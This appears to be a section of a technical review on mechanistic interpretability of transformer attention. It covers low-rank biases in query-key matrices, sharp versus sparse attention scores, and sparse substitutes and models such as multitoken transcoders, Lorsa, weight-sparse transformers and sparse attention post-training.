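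### A bias towards few strong directions

Training $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as separate matrices may itself favour a small number of directions. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, studied a one-layer model with a fixed output stage and a limit on the size of its weights, which they gradually relaxed. The attention weights approach the smallest solution in which the best token's score exceeds every other token's by at least 1. What counts as smallest depends on how the model stores $\Omega$:

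- If it learns $\Omega$ as one matrix, the solution minimises the Frobenius norm, and so the sum of the squared singular values.
- If it learns $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, the solution minimises the nuclear norm, which is the plain sum of the singular values.

To produce a singular value $\sigma$ from two matrices with the smallest sum of squares, give each a factor of $\sqrt\sigma$. Half the sum of their squares is then $\sigma$, whereas a single matrix would contribute $\sigma^2$. Suppose singular values of (3, 0) and (2, 2) would both work. Their sums are 3 and 4, so the penalty on separate matrices is lower for (3, 0), which uses only one direction. Their sums of squares are 9 and 8, so the penalty on a single matrix is lower for (2, 2).

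Tarzanagh and colleagues also prove that the rank can't exceed the number of training examples. This bound is useful for small datasets but places no practical limit on a model trained on billions of tokens. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that normalised query and key matrices collapse in rank during a later stage of training, again under simplifying assumptions.

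Lee's measurements of QK matrices showed that trained language models aren't close to the low-rank extreme, so this bias can't be the main reason for their sparse scores. The bias may still be present, since a head with many relations to learn could need many directions even after training has reduced their number.

### Low rank, sharp attention and few terms

A low-rank QK matrix has few directions, sharp attention puts most of its weight on a few tokens, and a sparse score has few large terms. A matrix of rank three produces at most three terms, but otherwise these properties can occur separately. Theories that explain one often explain little about the others.

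In their analysis of sharp attention, Vashisht and Ramaswamy found that one-layer models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how much they attended to the relevant tokens. When the weights that use the attended information are learned quickly, the model can succeed while favoring those tokens only weakly, so training does little to sharpen its attention. In one test, the loss came close to zero with only 20% of the attention on relevant tokens.

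They then raised the learning rate of the query and key weights by factors of 20 to 100. The share of examples with most of the attention on relevant tokens rose from 13% to 43% on a question-answering dataset, and from 42% to 77% on a test of subject–verb agreement. Test performance changed by about one point on each.

In their theoretical model, $\Omega$ keeps the same pattern throughout training and only its overall size grows. With 5 relevant tokens and 50 irrelevant ones, the relevant tokens start with 9% of the attention. Once $\Omega$ has grown enough to put their scores 5 points ahead, they get 94%. Every term in every score has grown by the same factor, so $S(v)$ hasn't changed. Attention can therefore become very sharp without the score becoming sparser.

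*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) also studies sharp attention, in heads that learn to attend to a few important positions, starting with the most informative. Attending to few positions does not determine how many terms contribute to each score.

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, give a case in which sharp attention and low rank pull in opposite directions. They model a text as a random walk, in which each token's vector is the previous one plus noise, and predict how many tokens can influence the output. The answer depends on the ratio

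$$\xi=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the QK matrix after adjusting for the spread of the tokens. A matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue has $\xi=\pm1$, and its attention stays fairly even at any strength. A matrix with 64 equal eigenvalues has $\xi=\pm8$, and its attention concentrates on fewer tokens as its strength increases. Real text is not a random walk, and their analysis also approximates softmax with straight lines, so these numbers don't carry over to GPT-2.

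Some invented heads show how the properties can combine:

| Head | Rank of $\Omega$ | Attention | Large terms per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches identical tokens using 64 nearly equal singular values | 64 | sharp | many |
| Reads one direction, along which all source tokens are alike | 1 | even | one |
| Has 64 aligned feature pairs, with one present | 64 | sharp | one |
| The same head with its weights close to zero | 64 | even | one |

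The third head is closest to what the toy model learns and to what the evidence suggests for many of the IOI heads. The sparsity of its scores depends on the text as well as the weights. If two tokens contained 30 of the head's feature pairs, their score would have 30 large terms, even with the same weights.

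## Models trained to use fewer attention components

Most of the evidence so far comes from models not trained to be sparse. Researchers can also impose sparsity, either by training a sparse substitute for an attention layer or by making the model itself sparse. Both approaches produce circuits that are much easier to read, but the circuits describe the substitute layer in the first case and the sparse model in the second.

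| Approach | What training limits | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Multitoken transcoder | the number of active features | a substitute that reuses the original attention weights |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | the number of active heads, and what each can copy | a substitute with its own attention weights |
| Weight-sparse training | the number of nonzero weights | a new model |
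| Sparse attention post-training | the number of token pairs that exchange information | an altered version of the original model |

### Functions spread over several heads

One reason to build a substitute is that a single head may be the wrong unit to study. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, a model can spread one function over several heads, and each head takes part in several functions.

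For example, suppose two heads copy the same feature to the destination, but the second writes it with a minus sign. The first head splits its attention equally between tokens A and B, and the second between B and the first token in the text, which lacks the feature. If A and B have the feature at equal strength, B's two contributions cancel, leaving only A's. Decomposing the first head's score would correctly explain why it attends equally to A and B, but would not show that the feature in the heads' combined output comes only from A.

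Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model by training multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features. An encoder first computes how active feature $f$ is at each source token, $a_f(s)$. The transcoder then moves these activations to the destination $d$:

$$z_f(d)=\sum_s\Big(\ell_{f0}\,I_{ds}+\sum_h \ell_{fh}\,w^h_{ds}\Big)\,a_f(s).$$

Here $w^h_{ds}$ is the original head $h$'s attention weight from $d$ to $s$, and $I_{ds}$ is 1 when $d$ and $s$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The learned numbers $\ell$, which can be negative, give each feature its own mix of the layer's attention patterns. A decoder then turns the moved activations into a prediction of the layer's output.

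When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also became harder to interpret, more often linking tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues call this moderate evidence for superposition, which seems right, since the unrestricted transcoder would probably have some advantage even without superposition.

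Functions may also extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors (the information that heads copy) of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders did to reach the same error.

Multitoken transcoders take the original attention weights as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended to a token. A researcher would still have to decompose the scores of every head in a feature's mix and then work out how the resulting patterns combine.

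### Lorsa

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious substitute, a layer with many simple heads that compute their own attention. To keep these heads simple, they considered a penalty on each head of

$$\big(\lVert\Omega\rVert_*\,\lVert A\rVert_*\big)^\beta,\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and $A$ is the output-value matrix.

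With $\beta$ between ½ and 1, the penalty favours separating unrelated functions into different heads but keeping an induction function in one head. Suppose a head performs $N$ unrelated functions, each with one query-key direction pair and one output direction, all of strength 1. The penalty is $N^{2\beta}$ if they share a head and $N$ if each has its own, so separating them lowers the penalty when $\beta$ is above ½. For an induction function that matches tokens along $N$ directions and copies along $M$, the penalty is $(NM)^\beta$ in one head and $NM$ if each combination of matching and copying directions has its own head, so keeping it together gives the lower penalty when $\beta$ is below 1.

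Some of the heads they obtained were interpretable, but the results were messy and they couldn't resolve the training problems. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a similar design, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa head reads information along one direction $a_h$ and writes along one direction $b_h$. Its activation at the destination is

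$$z_h=\sum_s w^h_s\,(a_h\cdot y_s),$$

where $y_s$ is the residual vector at source token $s$ and $w^h_s$ is the Lorsa head's own attention weight. Only the heads with the largest activations at a token contribute to the layer's output, which is the sum of their $z_h b_h$. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and that of the original attention layer.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Independent sets of query and key weights | Active Lorsa heads per token |
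|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

In Pythia, 64 Lorsa heads share each set of query and key weights. A group is therefore much like one ordinary head whose 64 output directions can switch on separately. He and colleagues would have preferred independent heads with simpler matching, but performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, even though smaller groups kept the number of parameters fixed.

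These results suggest that a single attention function may need several query-key dimensions. This is compatible with the low counts in ordinary models because different tokens can use different directions.

In an experiment on training choices, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained, compared with 12.4% when its query and key weights were fixed at their original values. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something about matching that the original weights do not contain. The difference is small, though, so the original weights already contain most of what Lorsa uses for matching.

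### What Lorsa found

One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". Two original induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute to it almost equally. Its score comes mainly from pairing a feature for the current word, such as "thank", with features at the source position for "you" and for "thank" as the previous word. Lorsa can therefore represent in one head the matching that the original model divides between two.

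Other heads perform induction for surnames or abbreviations, continue number sequences, or attend to the first token. In Llama, several heads attend from all later tokens in a sentence to the text's topic, such as the presidency.

Llama's arithmetic heads show how several rough functions can combine into a precise one. For "36+62=", three heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

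For each Lorsa head in Pythia, He and colleagues estimated how many original heads supplied 90% of its output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere they report that only about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, which doesn't match this count. Some of the spreading could come from Lorsa itself, since its training uses only the layer's total output, not each head's contribution.

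Automated descriptions of Lorsa heads were about as accurate as those of sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the rest. In the version published at ICLR 2026, He and colleagues describe induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens. They also report clean circuits from an early attempt to make an entire toy transformer sparse.

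However, most Lorsa heads were inactive, and early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed the queries or keys of later ones failed. That failure leaves a serious gap in explaining attention scores, because induction depends on this kind of connection.

### A substitute can reach the same output differently

In the example with tokens A and B, a single Lorsa head could attend only to A and produce the same output as the two original heads together. It would describe their joint effect well, but decomposing its score would explain an attention pattern that neither original head has.

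A related problem can occur in cross-layer transcoders, which replace MLPs and can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests them on a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. Lorsa imitates one layer at a time, so it cannot skip layers like this, but it can still rearrange the computation within a layer.

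A small language model with known MLP units shows roughly how large the mismatch can be. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and at most eight active at a time. It then trained a transcoder to imitate one of these MLPs, with the same number of units and the same limit on how many could be active.

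The transcoder's error was about 1%, yet the average cosine similarity between each true output vector and its closest match was 0.709. A sparse autoencoder trained only on the MLP's output had an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465. Learning from inputs as well as outputs clearly helped, which is encouraging for Lorsa because it does the same. But the transcoder did not recover the true units exactly, even under favourable conditions, and Lorsa's error is much larger. Training Lorsa on an attention layer with known units would test more directly whether it recovers them.

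### Weight-sparse transformers

If the model itself is sparse, researchers can study it directly instead of studying a substitute that may not match it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, and they gradually allowed fewer nonzero entries. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed at most one in four activations to be nonzero.

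To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it, fixing all other nodes at their average activation. A node is an individual neuron or a single coordinate that a layer reads, writes or uses in attention. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

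Sparse weights also make attention scores easier to split. A score is the sum of $q_c k_c$ over the coordinates $c$ of the query and key. In an ordinary head, these coordinates have no particular meaning, because applying the same rotation to all queries and keys leaves every score unchanged. In a weight-sparse model, such a rotation would make many of the zero weights nonzero, so training for sparsity can favor particular coordinates.

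The circuit for quotation marks, for example, uses one query-key coordinate. The query is nearly constant and the key detects an opening quotation mark, so the head attends to that mark whatever the current token is. A separate coordinate encodes whether the mark is single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head with nearly constant scores averages an "open bracket" signal over the text. A later head uses this average as its query and attends to the text only if the resulting score is high enough to compete with a fixed alternative. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model did make this mistake, as did similarly capable dense models. This successful prediction on new inputs supports the explanation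 much more than the circuit's small size does, although the dense models could fail on long lists for another reason.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists unstable training and scaling as the main limitations.

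Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model along with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models share some usable information, but not that they compute it in the same way.

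Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights can be interpreted on ordinary text, without choosing a task first. A language model described when removing each weight would matter, and the researchers tested each description on new text. The descriptions passed for about 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in the second model's dense counterpart. The study sampled only MLP weights, not query or key weights.

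### Pruning can remove the attention pattern

Training a model to be sparse does not guarantee that a circuit extracted from it is faithful. In a 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and less consistent results on the third. But some of the circuits misrepresented the model.

One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended evenly to every token. The circuit still solved the task because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. It therefore left out what makes the head attend to the name in the full model, which is what score decomposition is meant to explain.

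Pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense version of the task with above 95% accuracy. In this version, male names should lead to "is" and female names to "when". The real task needed only about ten nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but pruning can evidently assemble behaviour that the model doesn't have.

In a third test, Drori pruned a model on a simplified IOI task using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. The full model was also right 81% of the time when the genders matched. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts, presumably because they predicted the opposite of the second person's gender.

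Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori stresses that these results are evidence against the pruning procedure, not against sparse training itself. A stricter test would remove many different combinations of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, since removing all of them at once can hide effects that cancel. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* describes parameter decomposition methods that build in this requirement. These methods split a model's weights into components and can apply to both attention layers and MLPs.

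### Making attention sparse after training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts from an existing model and reduces the number of token pairs that exchange information. Each pair gets a gate that is either open or closed, and the gate opens with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q\cdot k}},$$

where $q\cdot k$ is the attention score. The head computes its softmax as usual, then discards the information from tokens whose gates are closed. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target.

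With these gates, the size of a raw score matters as well as how far it exceeds other tokens' scores. In ordinary attention, a contribution that raises every score equally has no effect, but here it would open more gates.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Open connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so perplexity rose by only about 2–4%. The percentages of open connections overstate the change, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary model has 100% of its connections open by construction.

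Comparing circuits is fairer. Across several tasks, including IOI, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than in the original models. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

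The study suggests that much of the original attention was redundant, in the sense that a model can perform similarly without it. The original model may still have depended on it, since the study reports that directly limiting a trained model to its highest-scoring tokens breaks its performance. The weaker connections must therefore have done something useful, and post-training moved that work elsewhere or replaced it with another method.

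Having fewer open connections doesn't mean that each remaining score has fewer large terms, just as sharp attention doesn't in ordinary models. Measuring $S(v)$ in the same GPT-2 heads before and after post-training, with the rotation control used for Pythia, would show whether sparser attention also makes the scores sparser.
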